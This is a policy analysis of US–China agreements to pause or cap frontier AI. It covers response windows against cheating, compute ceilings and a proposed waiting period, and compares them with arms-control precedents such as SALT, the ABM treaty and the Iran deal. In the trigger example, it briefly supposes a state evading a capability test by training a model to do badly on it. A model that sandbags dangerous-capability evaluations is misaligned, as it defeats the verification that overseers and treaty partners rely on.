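The sooner a leading country expects to succeed, the more it stands to lose from a pause like the limit on missile defence that Reagan refused at Reykjavik. With the same discount factor as before, if the United States expected to win next year, a five-year delay would lose it 37 percent of what winning today would be worth. If it expected to win in 20 years, the same delay would lose it only 5 percent. A president who expected victory next year when it was 20 years away would therefore overestimate the loss about sevenfold.

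A follower has the opposite worry, that a freeze will keep it behind. If China thought it was two years from catching up with the United States, it would expect to be still two years away when a five-year freeze ended. It would probably refuse the freeze, even if it was really 15 years away and the freeze would have stopped the United States from extending its lead.

If both governments think decisive AI is decades away, they give up little by accepting a limit, so this may be the easiest time to agree on one. But neither has much reason to make the political effort. If decisive AI is actually closer than they think, they will start negotiating when one of them is about to win and a pause would require a much larger sacrifice.

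Pre-release testing is a smaller sacrifice, but a government's willingness to accept it also depends on when it expects decisive AI. Three months of tests take up a quarter of the remaining time if decisive AI is a year away, but very little of it if decisive AI is ten years away. The event that triggers the tests also matters. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express that China's binding rules apply mainly when a company offers AI to the public in mainland China. Official guidance goes further and asks developers to check safety during training. A US–China deal modelled on the binding rules could miss a company that kept its best model private and used it to build the next one. The technology could then be ready for its most important use before anyone had to test it.

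A ceiling on compute can also rest on a wrong forecast. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want Washington and Beijing to lead a group of countries that would cap the size of training runs and limit dangerous research. The right ceiling depends on how much compute a dangerous model needs, and that amount falls as researchers find better methods. Suppose negotiators set the ceiling at a sixteenth of what a decisive model would need today. If better methods halve the requirement every year, the ceiling works for four years. If they halve it every six months, it works for only two, and negotiators who assumed the slower rate will have expected the model two years too late, even though nobody has broken the agreement.

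Researchers disagree about how much better algorithms would undermine a limit on compute. In the online discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a plan for slowing AI, one commenter thought that somebody would probably publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and therefore wanted to restrict the publication of research. Another replied that about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of compute. If so, a limit would also slow the discovery of algorithms that might defeat it. A third, who had worked on the plan, thought that heavy restrictions on the supply of compute could by themselves gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

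### How long a pause could hold

Even if both governments want a pause, each has to be able to respond if the other cheats. The response window is the time a state has to act between a rival's secret breach of an agreement and the point when that breach becomes decisive. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how this window would shrink during a pause between a leader and a follower. Gan, an economist, took some of the numbers from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, and assumed others. The results are worked examples, not estimates of how long a real treaty would last.

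The follower starts six months behind. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from what the leader has already done. In the simplest version, its own research moves at a constant speed *a*, and diffusion closes a fixed fraction *k* of the remaining gap *G* each month. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after

ln(1 + kG/a)/k months

This takes longer than six months because the follower has less to copy as it gets closer. The follower needs 12 months if diffusion initially contributes 3.9 times as much as its own research. Gan set the 12 months as a target and worked backwards to how much the follower must rely on diffusion. In the full model, where research speeds up as AI improves, diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

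Next, both countries stop improving their models but continue safety research. The gap between them stays the same, but compute keeps doubling every six months. Gan assumes that research capacity grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. A follower that started cheating at the beginning of the pause would need 12 months to catch up. If it started a year into the pause, it would need 8.6 months, and if it started two years in, it would need 5.7.

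Finally, each government decides whether to comply. In Gan's example, compliance by both is worth 2.5 to each and a race is worth 1.0. A country that cheats without an answer gets 3.2, and its victim gets 0.6. Inspectors detect cheating at an average rate of *m* findings a month, which costs each country 27*m*. If they detect it within the response window of *w* months, the other country restarts and both are back in the race. The chance of that is 1 − e^(−mw), so cheating does not pay if

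m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w = 0.383/w

Compared with a race, successful cheating gains a country 2.2 and cooperation gains it 1.5. Neither country will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Monitoring within that limit can deter cheating only if the response window is at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and from then on enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth.

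The table shows how far this date moves when the assumptions change.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
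| AI progress after the starting point takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable. When Gan lowers the assumed risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent, a window of 5.44 months is enough. The proposed pause lasts 36 months. The figure of 31.8 months for cheaper monitoring is the point after which the scheduled restart would come before a cheating follower could catch up, not the point at which the pause breaks down.

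The last row matters most for forecasts of when decisive AI will arrive. Gan models the period between AI that can automate AI engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Doubling that period from 18 to 36 months barely changes how long the pause can hold. In this model, it is therefore more important for governments to know how quickly a cheating rival could catch up than when AI would otherwise have become decisive. But the longer period raises the chance of catastrophe after a full 36-month pause from 2.3 to 10.3 percent.

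### What the model assumes

In this model, monitoring can deter cheating even though cheating would usually succeed. At the start of the pause, inspectors need only a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time, because the prospect of returning to a race makes cheating unattractive. A government that would accept no more than a 10 percent chance of successful cheating would need more than three times as much monitoring as either country would pay for. Presidents who fear for their country's survival may well set such a limit.

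Gan also treats the leader's position as lost once a cheating follower overtakes it. But in the same simulation, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the paused leader and still lose the race, because the leader would restart on schedule after 36 months and reach the end point first, in month 39.6. The model therefore describes a situation where even a temporary lead is valuable, for instance because a country could use it in a military crisis. If only the final result mattered, the follower would have much less to gain from cheating.

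Beliefs about danger matter at least as much. When Gan replaces the game's assumed risks with those of a scenario in which unrestrained development has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the pause can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before that window, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than answer a breach, so its threat to restart isn't credible. If the chance is 25 percent, the pause can hold for only about three days, because cooperation is worth less. Mutual racing remains a possible outcome throughout, so governments in the model may not choose a pause even when one can hold.

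### Misjudging the gap

In Gan's model, the most damaging mistake is to overestimate how long a rival would need to catch up. If the follower has as much compute as the leader and is still six months behind, it needs 4.4 months to catch up instead of 12. No pause can then hold at the original monitoring cost. At half that cost, a window of 3.45 months is enough, so a pause could at least begin.

Suppose two governments don't know this. They believe the follower needs 12 months, and they pay for just enough monitoring to deter it from cheating. If it needs only 4.4 months, the chance of catching it in time is 13 percent instead of 32 percent. Cheating is then worth 2.9 to the follower, before monitoring costs, while compliance is worth 2.5. The pause would look stable to the leader, but the follower would have a reason to break it.

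The opposite mistake prevents a deal that would have worked. If the leader thinks the follower has equal compute when it really needs 12 months, the leader will refuse a pause that could have held for a year and a half.

American officials could overestimate how long the United States can pause before China catches up if they assume that China depends heavily on copying. In Gan's model, a follower that gets most of its progress from diffusion slows down when the leader stops, and takes 12 months to catch up. A follower that had been advancing at the same pace through its own research doesn't slow down, and catches up in 6 months. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the window from 12 months to 14.9, provided the follower can't replace what it loses. Nobody has shown how much of China's progress comes from distilling American models.

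Estimates of the American lead also differ. Trump's range was one to two years, while Amodei wrote in November that American companies were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Gan finds that, without diffusion, a pause can begin only if a follower with equal compute is at least 11.6 months behind, or 7.3 months behind if it has half the leader's compute. With a lead of one to two years, a pause could begin even if the rival had as much compute as the United States, but a six-month lead would be too short even if the rival had half as much. A large lead, which Trump treats as a reason to reject restraint, would also make restraint safer.

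A pause between countries that are level has another problem, because a country that cheats is immediately ahead. The pause could hold until month 12.4 if the cheater needed a 12-month lead to win, but it could not start if a six-month lead were enough.

Gan assumes that governments know how capable each other's AI is and that inspectors never report a breach that did not happen. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), studies how much safety countries choose when they have different information about national capabilities. As Gan describes it, their main question is how uncertainty and the decisiveness of a race affect its risk. Gan follows capability month by month, which shows how a response window shrinks, but leaves out the uncertainty they study. This section infers the effects of misjudging the gap by comparing Gan's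 examples, so it does not account for anything the two governments might learn from each other's behaviour during the pause.

### A five-year pause

The AI Futures Project recommends a much longer pause in *AI 2040*, which it calls Plan A. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause frontier AI in 2035, when it matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. The group says that the scenario is not a prediction, and that without the deal superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

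The plan starts with little time to spare, and a deal in 2029 would come too late if superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2028. If it would not have arrived until 2045, the two governments might struggle to keep paying for inspections against a danger that had not appeared.

The pause in Plan A also lasts much longer than any in Gan's examples. If Gan's calculation is extended to five years, the follower's catch-up time falls to about 1.1 months. With the other assumptions unchanged, monitoring would have to cost roughly a sixth as much as in the main example to sustain the pause. The comparison is imperfect because Gan's pause begins at an earlier stage of AI development, but the growth of compute would cause the same difficulty at either stage.

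The plan's supporters expect monitoring to be cheap. Each country would declare its compute, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. According to Rodriguez and Cox, supporters believe that about 99 percent of the relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that verification would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new one. Supporters also argue that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. That is probably true while the open projects are running, but a secret project could gain on them during a pause.

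Security risks may be a bigger drawback of inspections than their expense. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector who can confirm that a data centre is not training a new model may also learn how to attack it. Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources, so the example may understate the drawbacks of inspections.

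Plan A addresses the growth of compute more directly, by having the countries lose the compute they had added since signing the deal if it collapsed. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes switches that would let each country disable the other's new data centres, and a proposal to build some in third countries, where a rival could destroy them without starting a world war. American data centres might be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If this worked, much of the compute added during the pause would be useless to a country that openly broke the agreement. The plan would not affect hidden chips, and each government would have to accept that its rival could switch off part of its economy.

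The plan also calls for several companies in several countries to reach similar capabilities, so that no single project gains an overwhelming lead. That would reduce the fear of domination by one country, but it may make a pause harder to keep, because in Gan's model rivals that are more alike have less time to respond to a breach.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains that the AI Futures Project also considered a complete and permanent pause, but expects it would collapse within years or decades. The race would then resume, perhaps in worse conditions. The longer the pause lasted, the greater the risk that somebody would secretly develop superintelligence. These objections apply to a five-year pause too, though less strongly.

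### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In a September 2026 essay, he proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating limits among democracies, and finally seeking agreement with other countries, including China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* quotes his hope that a slowdown would provide "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability.

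On 30 November he proposed that Congress require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his view that AI can't yet build its successor without people but may be able to soon. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, with an exemption for safety research. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

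This would be an American law, not a deal with China, and it could shrink the United States' lead. At worst, each wait would delay the next model by the full length of the wait. If China did not slow down too, two to six such delays would use up the lead, by Amodei's own estimate of its size. The real loss would probably be smaller, because companies could keep working with their older models while they waited. Amodei has tried to limit the loss. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants to restrict chip sales to China and prevent the theft and copying of American models.

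These measures make it harder to get China to wait as well. Zhao thinks Beijing will probably judge such a proposal by its effect on competition as well as on safety. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's September plan an attempt to curb China's AI. If Chinese leaders expect to catch up soon, they will see a mutual slowdown combined with chip controls as a way to stop them.

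Gan tested a similar rule, under which researchers must use the model from a fixed number of months earlier. For the leader alone, the rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 68 percent. But when the follower keeps racing, the chance that either country causes one rises from 80 to 87 percent. The rule slows the leader most at the end, when models are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to reach the same dangerous level. This result depends on the assumption that the danger ends when the first country finishes. If both countries continue to the end, the rule lowers the chance from 99 to 97 percent. Gan did not test a rule that both countries follow, which a US–China deal would need.

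Verification would be a problem even within the United States. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original starting date for its delayed training run, so outsiders can't confirm how long the delay was. A company or government that wanted credit for restraint could announce an early date and then postpone it. A wait that begins when a model finishes training is easier to check, if evaluators inside the company can see when that happens and what the model does next. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to admit such evaluators. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but Zhao says China's current rules give outside evaluators no continuing role inside a company while it develops a model.

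## Writing agreements that survive a wrong date

Amodei's proposed wait would begin when a company finished training a model, so it would work the same way whether that happened in 2027 or 2037. Negotiators can write other terms that depend less on a forecast.

| Device | How it works | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Short term with renewal | The agreement ends after a few years unless both sides extend it | Early error: paying for limits on a technology that is still far off |
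| Measured trigger | An obligation begins when a test or a count passes an agreed level | Either error, if both sides trust the measurement |
| Rule for future technologies | Nobody may deploy a new technology that does the same job until both sides agree on terms | Late error: leaving out a technology that seemed too remote to limit |
| Monitoring with time to respond | Limits and inspections keep a rival at least a set time away from success | Late error: missing a rival's secret progress |

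A short term can also limit the damage from a late error, but only if the agreement expires before the technology arrives.

### A five-year freeze

The *Interim Agreement* (1972), one of the first SALT agreements, froze the number of Soviet and American missile launchers for five years, or until a fuller treaty replaced it, so neither country had to predict the nuclear balance beyond 1977. Either could leave with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. To give the deadline some force, the American delegation warned that without a fuller treaty within five years, the United States might have grounds to leave the missile defence treaty signed the same day.

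The freeze on launchers held, but the deadline did not produce a treaty. After Ford and Brezhnev agreed on an outline in 1974, the talks stalled for about five more years, according to the encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties*. Shortly before the freeze expired in October 1977, both governments announced they would keep to it while they negotiated. The United States did not carry out its warning. President Carter and Brezhnev signed a successor treaty in 1979, but the Senate never approved it.

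Five years was also too long for MIRVs, the technology that mattered most. The agreement let both countries modernise their missiles, and the Soviet Union tested MIRVs in 1973, the agreement's second year. A clause that reopened talks after the first Soviet test would have taken effect then, instead of when the agreement expired in 1977. It might not have achieved much, because Kissinger was already seeking limits on MIRVs by 1973.

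The agreement worked better where it set a limit that both sides could measure. They agreed that neither would enlarge its missile silos by more than 10 to 15 percent, but they could not agree on what counted as a "heavy" missile, so the United States announced its own definition. The Soviet Union later deployed the SS-19, which was much larger than the light missile it replaced. The United States could complain but could not show a breach, because the Soviet Union had never accepted the American definition.

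Renewal can itself cause disputes. When New START was about to expire in 2021, some experts wanted a short extension, on the condition that Russia negotiate about other weapons. The Biden administration instead agreed to a five-year extension without conditions, as CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* describes. A shorter extension would have kept up the pressure on Russia, but it would also have put the existing limits at risk sooner.

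### Weapons that nobody had built yet

The 1972 missile defence treaty limited the interceptors, launchers and radars of the time. The negotiators knew that someone might later invent a defence that used none of these, so they added a statement about systems "based on other physical principles". Under this statement, the two countries would discuss specific limits on any such system and agree on them by amending the treaty. The Department of State (1972) explained in a letter to President Nixon that the treaty would not permit either country to deploy such a system until it was amended. The rule required no forecast, since it would apply whenever the new system appeared.

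The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was less clear about testing space lasers than about deploying them. One article banned the development, testing and deployment of missile defences in space. On the traditional reading, this ban covered lasers, because the treaty defined a missile defence by its function. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a looser reading. Its lawyers argued that the definition covered only the kinds of components that existed in 1972. If it had covered new kinds too, they said, the negotiators would not have needed a separate statement about them. On this reading, the United States could test lasers in space and had to reach an agreement only before deploying them.

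The 1972 letter mostly supports the traditional reading. It describes the definition as functional and lists the ban on testing in space with no exception for new types of system. But its passage on future systems mentions only deployment, which gave the administration's lawyers a basis for arguing that testing them was allowed. The dispute contributed to the failure at Reykjavik. Congress paid only for tests that fitted the traditional reading, and the Clinton administration formally returned to it in 1993.

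Neither country deployed a defence based on new physical principles before the United States left the treaty in 2002. This is weak evidence that the rule worked, because no such defence was ready. The dispute does show that negotiators should set separate rules for research, testing and deployment, because research and testing are the only stages a rule can affect while a weapon is far off.

### Keeping Iran a year away

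The 2015 agreement between Iran and six major powers limited Iran's ability to enrich uranium, so it did not depend on a forecast of when Iran would want a bomb. The Obama administration aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the deal, Iran was two or three months away. Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and gave up nearly all of its enriched uranium, and inspectors monitored what remained. If Iran broke the limits, other governments would have months to respond.

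This worked while both sides kept the deal. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was observing the main limits, but President Trump left the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, mostly openly, and restricted the inspectors in 2021. By 2025, the one-year margin had shrunk to a week or two, according to American estimates. Governments had years of warning but never agreed on a response that restored the limits.

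The agreement also relied on fixed dates. The main limits on centrifuges would ease after 10 years and those on enriched uranium after 15, whatever Iran's intentions were by then. Critics objected that Iran could simply wait for the limits to ease.

The rule for restoring United Nations sanctions on Iran was closer to a trigger. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes it as a somewhat automatic punishment. If a participant reported a serious breach, the sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later over Russian and Chinese objections.

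By then, six years had passed since Iran's first breaches and two months since Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites. The process began with a government's complaint instead of a measurement, so its timing depended on politics.

### One contract for two forecasts

An example with invented numbers shows how a measured trigger can help. State A and State B are negotiating a cap on large AI training runs for the next 20 years. They agree on which abilities would make AI dangerous, but A expects AI to have them in four years and B in 16. Each state would lose 10 a year under the cap. Without a cap, each would lose 30 a year once AI became dangerous. If the talks fail, they will sabotage each other's projects, and the sabotage will cause total losses of 200 for A and 120 for B.

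If the cap starts after t years, where t is between 4 and 16, the expected losses are

A: 30(t − 4) + 10(20 − t) = 80 + 20t

B: 10(20 − t) = 200 − 10t

A will accept a start within six years, but B will not accept one before year eight. No starting date suits both.

Suppose they instead agree to test every new model and to start the cap when one scores above 80 on a test of dangerous abilities. Testing adds 1 a year to each side's losses. A expects 16 years of the cap and a total loss of 180, while B expects four years and a total loss of 60. Both prefer this to sabotage, so they can sign the same contract even though each thinks the other is wrong about the date.

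If a model passes 80 in year four, B will face a much longer cap than it expected. It will still prefer losing 10 a year to losing 30. But if B thought the new AI would give it a decisive lead, it might leave the agreement at that point. A trigger therefore works better for a danger that both states share than for a power shift.

B could defeat the contract by hiding its capability, either by keeping its best model private or by training a model to do badly on the test. Each year that this delays the cap adds 20 to A's losses. A already expects to lose 180 and will accept no more than 200, so it will sign only if it expects a delay of at most one year.

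The two states may also disagree about a test result. Suppose A's laboratory scores a model at 82 and B's scores it at 78. If the cap starts only when both agree, B can delay it by rejecting A's result. If A's result alone is enough, B has to worry about false alarms. B could accept a cap that started as early as year ten, six years before it thinks one is necessary, but no earlier. A neutral laboratory could settle the dispute if both states trusted it with their best models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how to verify that test results are authentic, but A can't learn anything from an authentic result about a model that B never submitted.

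### Two proposals for AI

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a full draft treaty. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval from American and Chinese inspectors for any run above 10²². The draft limits compute because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

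Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year as methods improve. Their draft agreement provides for a review conference every three years. If the estimate is right, a training run at the compute limit would by the first review match one that needs 27 times as much compute today. The draft therefore also bans research that would improve the methods.

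It also includes a partial trigger. A technical body would test models trained within the limits and use the results to propose changes. In an emergency, its director could lower the limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. This would protect against a sudden surprise for a month. Either government could then restore the old limit by withholding approval if it still thought the danger was far off.

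The draft would let large training runs use only methods on an approved list, so a new method would be banned by default until the technical body added it. This rule is clearer than the 1972 statement because it covers training as well as deployment. But it would be hard to enforce against a method that needed only a few ordinary computers.

A more basic weakness of monitoring is that the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of an order from the treaty's council, but the council would initially consist of those two countries and would need consensus to issue one. Each could still watch the other with its own intelligence services, and blocking an inspection would itself be suspicious.

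The treaty would have no end date. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, instead recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the deal for two years or end it. Finke acknowledges that companies might spend the last months of a fixed term preparing to race. But conditions can also be manipulated. If governments agreed to relax the limits after a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause one.

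A wrong date would affect the two proposals differently. If dangerous AI arrived in year six, Finke's agreement might lapse a year too early. If it did not arrive for 30 years, the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues could impose decades of unnecessary limits, because both governments would have to agree to relax them.

The proposals also differ on how a country could leave. Scher and colleagues would require it to give 12 months' notice and to give up or disable its large chip clusters. A government that wanted to leave to race would probably refuse. Finke suggests four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build, so that members could leave in time if an outsider began to catch up. This notice would add four months to the response window that Gan calculates, unless the country cheated instead of announcing its exit.

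### Reassuring rivals about future power

These devices limit what a state can build. Patell and Guest ask what the United States could do if it built powerful AI anyway and its rivals feared that it would use the AI to destroy them as independent states. It could try to show that it would not do so. This is the commitment problem again, because the promise matters most once the United States no longer needs to keep it.

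Spending money to show good intentions would not help much, because an aggressive government would gain even more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive attack and so would be willing to spend just as much. A penalty for breaking the promise is more useful, but in Patell and Guest's model it works only if it is at least as large as the gain from domination. Damage to a country's reputation is unlikely to be large enough. The United States could also build AI that refused to help attack other countries, but nobody can yet make models refuse reliably, and a later model might lack the restriction.

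Patell and Guest also consider escrow, in which the United States would hand valuable assets to a third party and lose them if it broke its word. If the assets came back on a set date or when AI reached a set level, the United States could wait for them and then attack. They suggest keeping American chips in another country indefinitely while American companies used them remotely, or returning assets only long after AI reached the agreed level. Even then, the assets might seem trivial to the United States if powerful AI had made it far richer, and it might be able to take them back by force.

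Partial reassurance may be enough, because rivals are also unsure whether AI can give anyone such power and whether the United States will get it first. As in the earlier bargaining example, a rival that expects a smaller power shift can tolerate a closer date. Restraint could therefore make it less dangerous for a rival to expect that date too early, even without correcting the mistake.

### Monitoring that reveals too much

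All four devices need some way to check compliance. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is the risk that monitoring will expose military secrets. No deal is possible if one side needs more monitoring than the other can safely allow.

The expected date affects how much monitoring is necessary. In their model, a secret programme succeeds with probability λ in each period, taken here as a year. If it does not succeed, monitoring detects that year's work with probability τ. The arming state keeps the deal if

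δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is the benefit a cheating state would lose from the deal if caught, G is its gain from having the weapon instead of being punished, and k is the cost of a year's secret work. Let S = 2, G = 6, k = 0.09 and δ = 0.9, which we hold fixed for simplicity. Monitoring must have a 5 percent chance of detecting the work if the expected wait is 20 years, 17 percent if it is ten and 60 percent if it is four.

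Suppose the arming state can safely allow no more than a 40 percent chance of detection. A deal is possible if the weapon is ten years away, but an early error that puts it at four years will prevent one. If a late error leads a government to expect the weapon in 20 years, it will settle for a 5 percent chance, which won't deter a rival that could finish in four.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several failed negotiations. Iraq obstructed inspectors after 1991 partly because it thought the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count. The 1972 freeze fits the same pattern, since the United States could count Soviet launchers by satellite without entering a Soviet base.

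If monitoring revealed only compliance, a deal would always be possible in their model, however quickly a state could arm. Engineers are therefore looking for ways to separate evidence of compliance from other secrets. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls this "filterability" and wants the inspected country to be able to check what inspectors collected and kept. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data centre's computers and the outside world, without requiring the two sides to trust the same processor. That could help at declared sites but does not address undeclared ones.

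Combining several verification methods could make each one less intrusive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers but notes that researchers have not yet studied many practical questions in detail. Vaynman argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) that better technology may not solve the problem, because it can also help inspectors learn things they were not meant to know. Daley adds that a rival could store data that looks harmless today and analyse it later with stronger AI.

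Governments also have to decide how much uncertainty they can accept. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

Daley suggests that the United States and China might start with a weaker agreement, which would require them to declare large training runs in advance but would not cap AI capabilities. Each would get some warning of the other's progress and could keep developing AI. Inspectors would have to detect an undeclared run while it was under way, because warning is of little use once the country has trained and copied the model. Even this agreement would appeal only to governments that did not expect a small lead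 to become permanent.
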